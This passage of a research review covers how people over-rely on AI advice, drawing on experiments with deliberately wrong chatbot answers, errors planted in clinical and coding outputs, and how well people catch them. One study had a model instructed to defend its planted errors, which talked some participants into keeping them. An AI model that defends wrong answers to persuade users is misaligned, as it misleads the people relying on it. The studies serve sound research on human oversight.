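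The actual person follows the AI in 50 cases and gets 65 right. An ideal decision-maker limited to following it 50 times would choose the 50 most promising cases and get 74 right. These scores allow a division of the loss:

Reliance loss = (78 − 74) ÷ (78 − 60) = 0.22

Discrimination loss = (74 − 65) ÷ (78 − 60) = 0.50

The person has thus gained 28% of what the clues made possible, lost 22% by following the AI too rarely and lost 50% by choosing the wrong cases to follow it. Telling this person how accurate the AI is might reduce the 22% loss, but reducing the 50% loss would require help in recognising when the AI is likely to fail. The framework can also measure results in money or harm instead of right answers, so that a serious mistake counts for more than a trivial one.

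Overreliance here means following the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would. A person who sensibly weighs the odds and then accepts a wrong answer has therefore not necessarily overrelied.

The distinction changes how to interpret an experiment by Bansal and co-workers, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analyzed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

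Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews gave people almost no chance to improve on the AI, which was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers. In a third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than people who saw it from the start.

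Estimating the ideal score is the method's weak point. If each case is a unique text, researchers cannot observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. The main re-analysis let the ideal decision-maker learn from the same data used to determine its score. This makes it look better informed than anyone could be and can inflate the discrimination loss. A more cautious calculation that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that people pick one of the two answers, but someone estimating a number or editing a draft can choose something in between.

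### Asking a second person instead of giving advice

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application of signal detection theory to AI advice. It combines ten datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks were diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, classifying online reviews, spotting deepfakes and false headlines, and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time.

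People's own judgement conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These averages imply a d′ of only about 0.43. Berger and colleagues count right advice as the signal and acceptance as the response, which gives a c of about 0.63 on these averages. Counting wrong outputs as the signal would give −0.63. Both values mean that people tended to reject advice that contradicted them, which explains much of their success against wrong advice.

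These figures don't cover errors that both people and the AI made. In four of the ten datasets, the people who saw advice had not first answered the same cases alone, so the researchers had to infer how many changed their minds by comparing their answers with those of a separate group that received no advice.

Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with a hybrid confirmation tree, which keeps the judgments independent. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's advice. The researchers simulated the procedure by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI.

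The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gains ranged from a negligible 0.2 points for beer reviews to 6.6 points. The tree did better mainly because tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, whereas people given its advice adopted it in 34% of such cases.

A simple model shows where the advantage comes from. Let h be the accuracy of each person, a the accuracy of the AI, H the share of right advice that people adopt after disagreeing, and F the share of wrong advice that they adopt. If the AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's mistakes, then:

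Accuracy of the tree = ha + h²(1 − a) + (1 − h)ah

Accuracy with advice = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − F) + (1 − h)aH

If people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the adoption rates are 34% and 20%, the tree scores 82.6% and people with advice score 75.4%. But the tree's score assumes that tiebreakers do equally well whether the AI is right or wrong. In the data, they chose the AI's answer in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected it in only 47% of those where it was wrong, because people and AI tend to find the same cases difficult. Using these rates cuts the tree's score to 79.6% and its lead from about seven points to four.

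The model correctly predicted which method would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. It also helps explain why advice fell short in particular tasks. On hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the tree by accepting more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and only much better discernment would have closed the gap.

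The tree usually kept its advantage when people saw AI explanations. Across 16 further comparisons, covering 50,390 decisions by people who saw explanations, the tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three. The three where it was less accurate all came from the hotel reviews, where tiebreakers were little better than chance. In the five studies that allowed a comparison by skill, people of every skill level did better in the tree than with advice if a medium or high performer broke the tie, and slightly worse if a low performer did.

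The extra accuracy required a second person to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while people with AI advice worked alone. The comparison therefore does not show whether the gain comes only from keeping the judgments independent or partly from adding another opinion. A real tiebreaker might also behave differently from the people in the simulation, because they would know the case was disputed.

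The tree is weakest at catching AI errors. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people working alone. It was still more accurate overall than people with advice because it was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, which happened far more often. Per 100 cases, the tree gave roughly eight more right answers where the AI was right and three fewer where the AI was wrong. An organisation would therefore do better with ordinary advice if accepting a wrong AI answer did more than about three times as much harm as failing to use a right one.

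## Experiments with planted wrong advice

To measure how much harm a wrong answer does, researchers need to know what people would have answered without it. In the usual experiment, two groups answer questions with known answers. One group works alone, and the other has an AI that gives the right answer to some questions and a planted wrong answer to others, selected at random. Random selection keeps the difficulty of the questions from distorting the results. A model's own errors tend to fall on hard questions that people also get wrong, so people's low scores on those questions might have little to do with the model's advice.

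The unaided group provides the baseline for measuring how much harm wrong advice does. Suppose 70 of 100 people answer a question wrongly after seeing wrong advice. If 20 of 100 unaided people get it wrong, the advice added about 50 errors, but if 65 do, it added only about 5. A group that saw right advice cannot serve as the baseline, because the difference between the groups would also include the benefit of right advice.

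### Puzzles and a chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three main experiments of this kind and a small online replication, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials in all. Participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Shaw and Nave used reworded versions of the puzzles and put a chat window with GPT-4o beside them. Hidden prompts made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot.

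In the first experiment, with 359 people, those working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The chatbot figures include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat, almost half the total.

When participants opened the chat, they gave the chatbot's answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Pooling all the experiments, including the conditions with time limits or rewards, lowers the second figure to 73.2%. These percentages cover only the puzzles on which participants opened the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles with wrong advice, so they followed the wrong advice on about 42% of those puzzles.

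Even 42% overstates the harm. Wrong answers rose by about 14 points, from 54.2% for people working alone to 68.5% for people with a chatbot that gave wrong answers. On most of the other puzzles where participants followed wrong advice, they would probably have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot gave the tempting wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". But they did not record what participants thought before opening the chat, so someone who merely confirmed their own wrong answer also counts as having surrendered.

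Even at this error rate, access to the chatbot raised overall accuracy to about 51% (averaged across right-advice and wrong-advice puzzles), five percentage points above the unaided group. Confidence rose more, from 65.3% to 77.0%, and did not fall significantly among participants who received wrong advice on more puzzles.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a single puzzle without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, it cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Some of these losses may come from people running out of time, because Shaw and Nave counted unfinished answers as wrong. They found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

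In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it.

| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Among people who opened the chat, a monetary reward and feedback raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and the acceptance rate for right answers from 87.6% to 92.2%. Discernment (d′), calculated from these averages, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They also became much better at solving puzzles alone, which may be why they caught more errors. With wrong advice, they still scored 19 points below the unaided score, compared with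 12 points for people without reward or feedback, but that difference is within the margin of error. Participants received both the reward and the feedback or neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

### When people can say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether an AI leads people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let participants decline to answer. They chose details that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

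In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also measured confidence. People without AI rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100, and people who could consult it rated theirs at 75.9. The AI therefore led people to give confident wrong answers to many questions they would otherwise have declined. A test that requires an answer would miss this change, because people without AI would have to guess too.

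Marcoccia and colleagues also tested financial incentives without feedback. Participants in some groups gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined to answer. In the experiment that reminded them of these stakes before every question, people with AI access were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% without stakes. Part of the gain may have come from avoiding the AI, since participants with money at stake requested its advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without. The five-point gain is smaller than the 15-point gain from combining reward and feedback on Shaw and Nave's wrong-advice puzzles. This suggests that feedback mattered, though the tasks are too different to be sure.

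### Physicians and planted diagnostic errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and co-workers report a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations shown to 22 of the physicians, and none in those shown to the other 22.

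The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their top diagnosis and the next steps they proposed. Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a raw difference of 11.6 points. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

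These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the raw loss on the cases with errors was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among physicians who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

The trial had no unaided group, so it shows that wrong advice led to worse diagnoses than right advice, but not whether it was worse than no advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the gap between right and wrong advice was 39.5 points, and 25.2 of those came from the benefit of right advice. If the same held for the physicians, most of their 11.6-point gap would also come from the benefit of right advice, not from harm done by wrong advice. The trial gives good reason to doubt that 20 hours of training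 makes physicians immune to a model's errors, but it cannot show whether training made them less susceptible, since everyone took it.

### High following and high resistance

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined seem to contradict these results. In those datasets, people who had the right answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI disagreed. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, by contrast, people who opened the chat followed wrong advice 80% of the time.

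Part of the conflict arises because the two percentages cover different groups. Berger and colleagues' figure covers only people who were already right, whereas Shaw and Nave's covers everyone who opened the chat, including those who would have been wrong alone. A rough conversion makes the two more comparable. In Shaw and Nave's study, 79.8% of participants who read wrong advice followed it, so at most 20.2% gave the right answer. If 45.8% would have been right alone, as in the unaided group, then at most 44% of those people still answered correctly (20.2 ÷ 45.8). The gap between 80% and 44% is still large, but much smaller than the original figures suggest.

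People may also have opened the chat mainly on puzzles they couldn't solve. For the survival rate to reach 80%, they would have to have been able to solve only about 25% of those puzzles alone. To match the unaided average, they would then have had to solve about 69% of the puzzles on which they left the chat closed. Judging by the totals for the wrong-advice puzzles, they solved only around 44% to 50% of those, so selective use cannot explain the whole gap.

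The 80% figure may be somewhat high. In the four datasets where people had not answered the same cases alone, Berger and colleagues compared people who received the AI's advice with a separate group who did not. If nobody in the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case, the researchers recorded zero acceptance of its advice. A case where everyone in that group made the AI's mistake could therefore count as perfect resistance, even though nobody had a right answer to give up.

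Prior commitment probably explains some of what remains. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested this by randomly assigning trainee teachers to judge a classroom scenario before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who judged first were less likely to reproduce wrong recommendations, and judging first helped mainly in those cases. When the recommendation was right, both groups scored above people who had no AI, so judging first did not simply make people ignore advice. But it also required them to write a plan and a reason for it, so they may have resisted wrong advice because they had thought about the scenario and could see where the AI's plan didn't fit, not because they felt bound to their first answer.

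*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* shows that an AI's wrong assessment can continue to mislead people after it disappears from view. Participants who judged a defendant's guilt before seeing the wrong assessment were more accurate than those who had seen it first. But the comparison used the first group's judgements from before the assessment appeared, so it does not test whether an earlier judgement helps people resist a wrong assessment.

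When participants can choose whether to consult the AI, their choice affects who sees wrong advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often, so the follow rate describes a relatively trusting group. But people also follow wrong advice they didn't request. When Marcoccia and colleagues displayed wrong answers automatically, participants without money at stake were right 7% of the time, compared with 11% in the earlier experiment, where participants had to request the answers. This comparison is limited because participants in the earlier experiment requested advice on almost every question.

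The puzzles also made the wrong advice easier to follow, because it matched many people's first thought. Wrong advice does not have to match an intuition to be followed, though, since few people have a strong intuition about the colour of a uniform in a film. In both the puzzles and the film questions, many participants had no solid answer of their own. By contrast, people judging whether a book review is positive, one of the tasks in Berger and colleagues' data, can see the evidence in the review, and they were right 88% of the time without advice.

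In signal detection terms, the two sets of people seem to have differed mainly in how readily they accepted advice. Neither set was good at telling right advice from wrong: d′ was about 0.6 for Shaw and Nave's participants, calculated from the follow rates after opening the chat, and 0.4 in Berger and colleagues' data. The sets differed much more in response bias (c). On the scale that Berger and colleagues use, where negative values mean a tendency to accept advice, c was about −1.1 for Shaw and Nave's participants and +0.6 for the people in the ten datasets. The comparison is approximate because the second figure covers only disagreements.

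### When following the AI is reasonable

Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a better system can be the best policy. Whether it is depends on how reliable the AI is and how sure the person is. Let a be the chance that the AI is right and h the chance that the person is right. If a question has two plausible answers and the mistakes of the two are unrelated, then when they disagree:

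Odds that the AI is right = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × [(1 − h) ÷ h]

| Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement | Person 46% reliable | Person 70% reliable | Person 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 50% reliable | 54% | 30% | 10% |
| AI 80% reliable | 82% | 63% | 31% |
| AI 95% reliable | 96% | 89% | 68% |

Someone who believes a chatbot is right 95% of the time should therefore accept its answer even when 90% sure of a different one. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had no warning that hidden prompts had made the chatbot far less reliable. In the third experiment, feedback could reveal the problem, but each person had the chatbot for only six puzzles, which left little time to learn. This defence of trusting the chatbot is limited, however, because a reader can check the price of the ball by adding two numbers, and a successful check settles whether the answer is right, however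 reliable the AI usually is.

Film details offer no such check. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following advice in their experiments could not have been sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants could not know that. With equal gains and losses of 10 cents, answering earns money on average whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, so people who expect a chatbot to be right that often have good reason to answer. When the researchers tried three leading models on the questions, all failed the hardest one but were frequently right on the others. The results show what happens when people apply reasonable general trust in a model to questions it is unusually bad at.

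Rejecting AI advice can also lower performance. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85% accurate, but some still replaced its recommendations with their own answers, which were right only about 25% of the time. An experimental treatment that made participants follow the AI 4.5 percentage points less often lowered their performance by 2.7 points.

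A 50% error rate gives researchers equal numbers of right-advice and wrong-advice trials, but it does not show how much harm a more reliable chatbot would do. Suppose people responded to each kind of advice as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and let e be the chatbot's error rate:

Accuracy with the chatbot = 71.0% − 39.5% × e

If the chatbot were wrong 5% of the time, people using it would solve 69% of the puzzles. They would do worse than people working alone only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. The formula assumes that people behave the same way whatever the error rate, which is doubtful. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and co-workers in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, intended to establish the system's credibility, before any wrong ones. People who have seen a long run of right answers may check less, so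 they could miss an even larger share of a chatbot's mistakes when it is rarely wrong.

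## Experiments with errors planted in drafts and documents

A summary or a drafted letter can be mostly right, unlike a chatbot's answer to a puzzle, which is right or wrong as a whole. Experiments with drafts can therefore show whether people find and fix an error in a text they otherwise use. Researchers have planted errors in summaries, travel plans, medical notes, replies to patients, models' written reasoning and code from AI agents.

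### How researchers plant an error

These experiments start from a correct text, because mistakes already in it would distort the count. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models and doctors can find errors in 3,848 clinical texts, of which 2,093 contain one planted error and the rest none. Most of the texts came from medical board exams. Annotators with medical training threw out any question with a faulty or ambiguous answer, then wrote either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient description.

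The next step is to change one thing in the text, and the kind of change determines what a reader needs to catch it. Liu and colleagues changed what a sneeze flushes out from "particulates" to "cells" in a summary of an article about sneezing. Anyone who looks at the article can see the difference. They also changed figures, such as admission prices in Copenhagen, which a reader can check online.

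A wrong inference is harder to check. One example from Ben Abacha and colleagues describes a woman whose hands began to hurt a few days after a mild respiratory infection. The correct version ends with "Prednisone is given" and the altered one ends with "Methotrexate is given". Every observation about the patient is still true, so a reader needs medical knowledge to see that the treatment doesn't fit.

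Researchers plant an omission by deleting something from a document. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, one of them by deleting the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that a lawyer can check a false citation against the record but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. Litvak's results fit this argument. The AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and all seven they missed were omissions. If people also miss omissions more often than other errors, a study that plants few omissions will overestimate how well they detect errors.

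Someone must then confirm that the change is an error and that nothing else has changed. This matters most when an LLM makes the change, since it may also reword other sentences. In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, a trainee planted errors in 100 reports, and board-certified radiologists decided together which to keep. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of an AI's scores for teaching videos but discarded eight of the alterations as invalid. Litvak spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, so a few may not be errors.

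Strict rules for verifying planted errors can also make the errors easier to find. For one set of real hospital notes, Ben Abacha and colleagues required each planted error to contradict at least two other parts of the note. These contradictions help confirm that the planted text is wrong, but they also give the reader at least two extra clues that may be absent when a model makes its own mistake.

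A pilot shows whether the errors are too obvious or too obscure. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models caught almost all of them, so it could not distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. Liu and colleagues piloted their survival-ranking task with 54 people. They kept the items that people ranked roughly correctly in their correct positions and moved the others further from theirs. For example, they moved a box of matches, which the experts ranked last of 15 items for survival on the moon, to third.

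If participants can question the model, researchers also have to control its replies. Otherwise the model might retract an error in one conversation and justify it in another. Liu and colleagues instructed the model to keep its errors and justify them, for example with the claim that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. All participants then see the same error, but none of them can recover by asking the model to check its answer, which sometimes works with an ordinary chatbot.

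Finally, researchers compare what participants produce with the list of planted errors. Liu and colleagues measured the share of errors retained, which shows how much participants missed or left uncorrected but not at which step the checking failed. Ben Abacha and colleagues instead scored three tasks: deciding whether a note contains an error, identifying the sentence that contains it, and writing a correction.

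| | Right about whether the note has an error | Also right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80% | 66% |
| Second doctor | 72% | 67% |

The first doctor was better at detecting errors but no better at locating them. On about one note in seven, this doctor correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence, which would have counted as a success if the task had only asked whether the note contained an error. The corrections were harder to score. Ben Abacha and colleagues measured how closely each one resembled a reference sentence, so a sound correction in different words could get a low mark.

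Researchers can also ask people to judge the whole draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people decide whether to accept AI output for writing tasks and give follow-up instructions. A rejection alone might mean that the person disliked the style, but an instruction to fix a particular claim shows that they found the problem.

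### Who keeps the errors in a summary or a travel plan

The 77 participants in Liu and colleagues' study came from two universities and were 22 years old on average. They had 15 minutes for each task. They could check the model by using common sense in the survival ranking task, by reading the 700-word article in the summary task, and by searching the web in the trip-planning task. The summary had 11 planted errors and the trip plan had 20.

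Participants ranked survival items both with and without the model, and their rankings were significantly further from the experts' when they had its help. Liu and colleagues made no such comparison for the summary or the trip plan. They plotted the distribution of retention scores but gave no average, so the study doesn't show how many errors a typical participant kept. Its main results are about what people did while they worked.

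A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. The researchers then looked for groups whose members had unusually high or low overreliance scores.

In the trip-planning task, people with high scores pasted text five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. They were also more likely to read the task page before turning to the model. In the ranking task, high scorers switched between the model's list and their own form three or four times in ten seconds, while low scorers read the model's answer and then completed the ranking themselves.

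Most surprisingly, nine participants who seemed to doubt the model still had high overreliance scores. They paused for a long time over the ranking and typed and deleted text in the chat. One participant described arguing with the model until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues had instructed the model to defend its errors, so this result may not mean that follow-up questions offer little protection. If the model had admitted its errors, the same doubts might have led participants to recover from them.

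All these links between behaviour and overreliance are correlations. Some are partly mechanical, since anyone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes the errors in it. Knowledge could explain others, since someone who knows that matches won't burn without oxygen needs to consult the model's list less and is also less likely to copy its mistake. The study therefore doesn't show that making people paste less, or read the instructions for longer, would help them catch errors.

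The set-up also encouraged quick copying. Liu and colleagues adjusted the tasks so that people would need the model to finish in time, told them to use it, and warned that they might earn less if they did not take the work seriously. The analysis gave every segment of a participant's recording the same overreliance score, based on the whole task, so a minute of careful checking counted as high-overreliance behaviour if the person later kept many errors. Of the 154 groups of segments the software found, only 18 both passed the consistency checks and had notably high or low scores. The checks included predicting the scores of recordings held back from the analysis, so those 18 results are less likely to be due to chance, but Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a reliable detector of overreliance.

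### Physicians editing replies to patients

Health systems already use LLMs to draft clinical notes and messages, on the assumption that a clinician will catch the mistakes. *From authoring to editing* points out that studies of AI-written notes have mostly measured time and workload, not whether this checking works. Biro and co-workers tested it for patient messages in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

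- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the family of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts. One physician fixed all four errors, but at least 13 missed any given error, and only five caught the one involving ketoacidosis.

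Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, which is at most nine people per draft. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) saw something similar with errors that weren't planted in *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, where 30 novices edited AI-written narration that describes videos for blind viewers. The novices rearranged clips, added details and adjusted the timing, but didn't always correct subtle inaccuracies. The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has checked a draft.

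Biro's team didn't have a group of physicians answer the same messages without AI, so the results don't show how many of the misses the AI caused. The comparison would probably matter less for the outdated vaccine advice, which a physician writing from scratch would have to remember or look up.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and co-workers suggest that the 14 drafts without serious errors made the physicians less vigilant. They did not vary the error rate, so this remains a hypothesis.

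Clinicians at work can also ignore a draft. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which examined naturally occurring errors, clinicians used only 132 of 1,570 drafts. The drafts they used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for the others.

### Noticing an error without changing a score

Biro's team inferred what physicians noticed from what they changed, whereas Dong and colleagues recorded noticing and changing separately. Their AI system, EduPanel, rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, marked how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

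Dong and colleagues counted an expert as catching an error if the expert rated their agreement with the AI's score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the AI's accurate scores. These rates give a discernment (d′) of about 1.1, which means the experts could distinguish accurate scores from wrong ones, but only to a limited extent. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors.

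The experts' agreement ratings show that they could tell accurate scores from planted errors, but they revised their own ratings almost as often after seeing accurate scores (17% of the time) as after seeing planted errors (21%). A study that recorded only revisions might have missed the experts' ability to detect errors, so researchers need to measure detection and correction separately.

The experts could reject the AI's errors without changing their own scores, so the low revision rate does not show that they failed to repair errors they had noticed. An expert who gave a video a 4 and then rejected the AI's planted 2 had nothing to correct. Even an expert who missed the error did no harm by keeping the 4. By contrast, an error in a patient message reaches the patient unless the physician acts. The same detection rate could therefore lead to very different amounts of damage, depending on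 whether people start from their own work or the model's.

It is less clear how often the planted errors misled experts. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of revised ratings moved towards the planted score, which would be about 11 ratings. But they compare this with a figure calculated from all ratings, revised or not, so the 17% may also be a share of all ratings. In that case, about 53 ratings moved towards the planted score, which is most of the revisions experts made after seeing a planted error.

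Teaching quality is also a matter of judgement, and the experts' independent ratings agreed only moderately. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. Using the experts' consensus alone would have caused a different problem, because it would have counted a valid objection from the AI as an error. In a video on cell division, the narrator put DNA replication in the wrong phase. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

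### What participants know about the errors

Participants who know that researchers have planted errors will search for them, which few employees do with a routine draft. But participants may assume that the researchers have checked the material if they hear nothing about errors. Dong and colleagues told the experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but not that anyone had altered the scores. The consent statement in Liu and colleagues' study described it as research on how people interact with an LLM and listed the data it would record, but did not mention errors.

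The task itself can also make people more alert to errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and co-workers in which radiologists checked 200 reports for planted errors. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of them, and less senior colleagues caught 80.0%. The physicians in Biro's study, whose task was to answer patients, caught about a third. Part of the gap must come from the errors themselves, since a spelling mistake or a confusion of left and right is easier to see than a missed diagnosis. People can also miss errors when they are looking for them. The two doctors in Ben Abacha and colleagues' study knew that a note might contain an error, and they judged 80% and 72% of the notes correctly, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

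Researchers who conceal planted errors from participants have a duty to reveal them afterwards. In Sim and colleagues' experiment, a misleading summary distorted what participants remembered of an accident they had watched on video, so people who summarise a false account of sneezing may well go on believing it. The risk is greater for a physician who has just approved outdated vaccine advice. A useful debriefing would list each planted error with its correction, because someone who learns only that "some content was false" can't tell which parts to disregard. Liu and colleagues describe no debriefing. Debriefed participants will also be suspicious of the next draft, which makes it hard to test the same professionals twice.

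Professionals are expensive to recruit, so the samples are small, which is a serious limitation. In Biro's study, 15 of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis (75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 89%). Dong and colleagues collected 312 ratings of planted errors, but from only 12 experts. They calculated the margin of error for detection by resampling the videos, not the experts, so it does not show how much the results might change with a different dozen experts.

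The number of errors is small too. With one missed blood clot and one missed case of ketoacidosis, Biro's study can't show whether physicians tend to overlook urgent conditions in AI drafts or just had trouble with these two messages. More errors per physician would help, but adding them to the same 18 drafts would raise the error rate above 22%, which might make participants suspicious. At an error rate of 5%, each physician would have to review 80 drafts to encounter four errors.

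## Experiments on checking the work of AI agents

A physician can read a drafted reply to a patient in a minute or two. An AI agent may deliver a finished program or a price comparison along with a record of dozens of steps, such as the pages it opened, the commands it ran and its reasons for each. The user usually has no answer of their own to compare it with, because people use agents to avoid doing the task themselves. RAIR and RSR are calculated from the user's own first answer, so they don't fit this situation.

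The error may also occur well before the final result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people asked a web-browsing agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay different prices. If the family is local, the answer will be wrong even if every later step is correct. The final figure doesn't show the assumption, so a reader has to find it in the record or think to ask about it.

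### Where checking failed in a coding experiment

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and co-workers asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an obvious defect, which made automatic tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, and the tests passed. Participants had to get the code through the tests before moving on, but they were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

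One program had to calculate what each member of a club owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds too, so if a member was charged $50 and then refunded $50, the program reported a total of $50 instead of zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily expose this mistake. Testing a cancelled charge would not expose it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to test a charge together with a refund, or spot the mistake by reading the code. They then had to realise that $50 was wrong, correct the code and check the correction.

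The researchers followed 71 silent-defect cases through these stages, using participants' messages, test runs and edits.

| Stage | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| Participant checked beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
| Check addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
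| Participant fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by inspecting and editing the code, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

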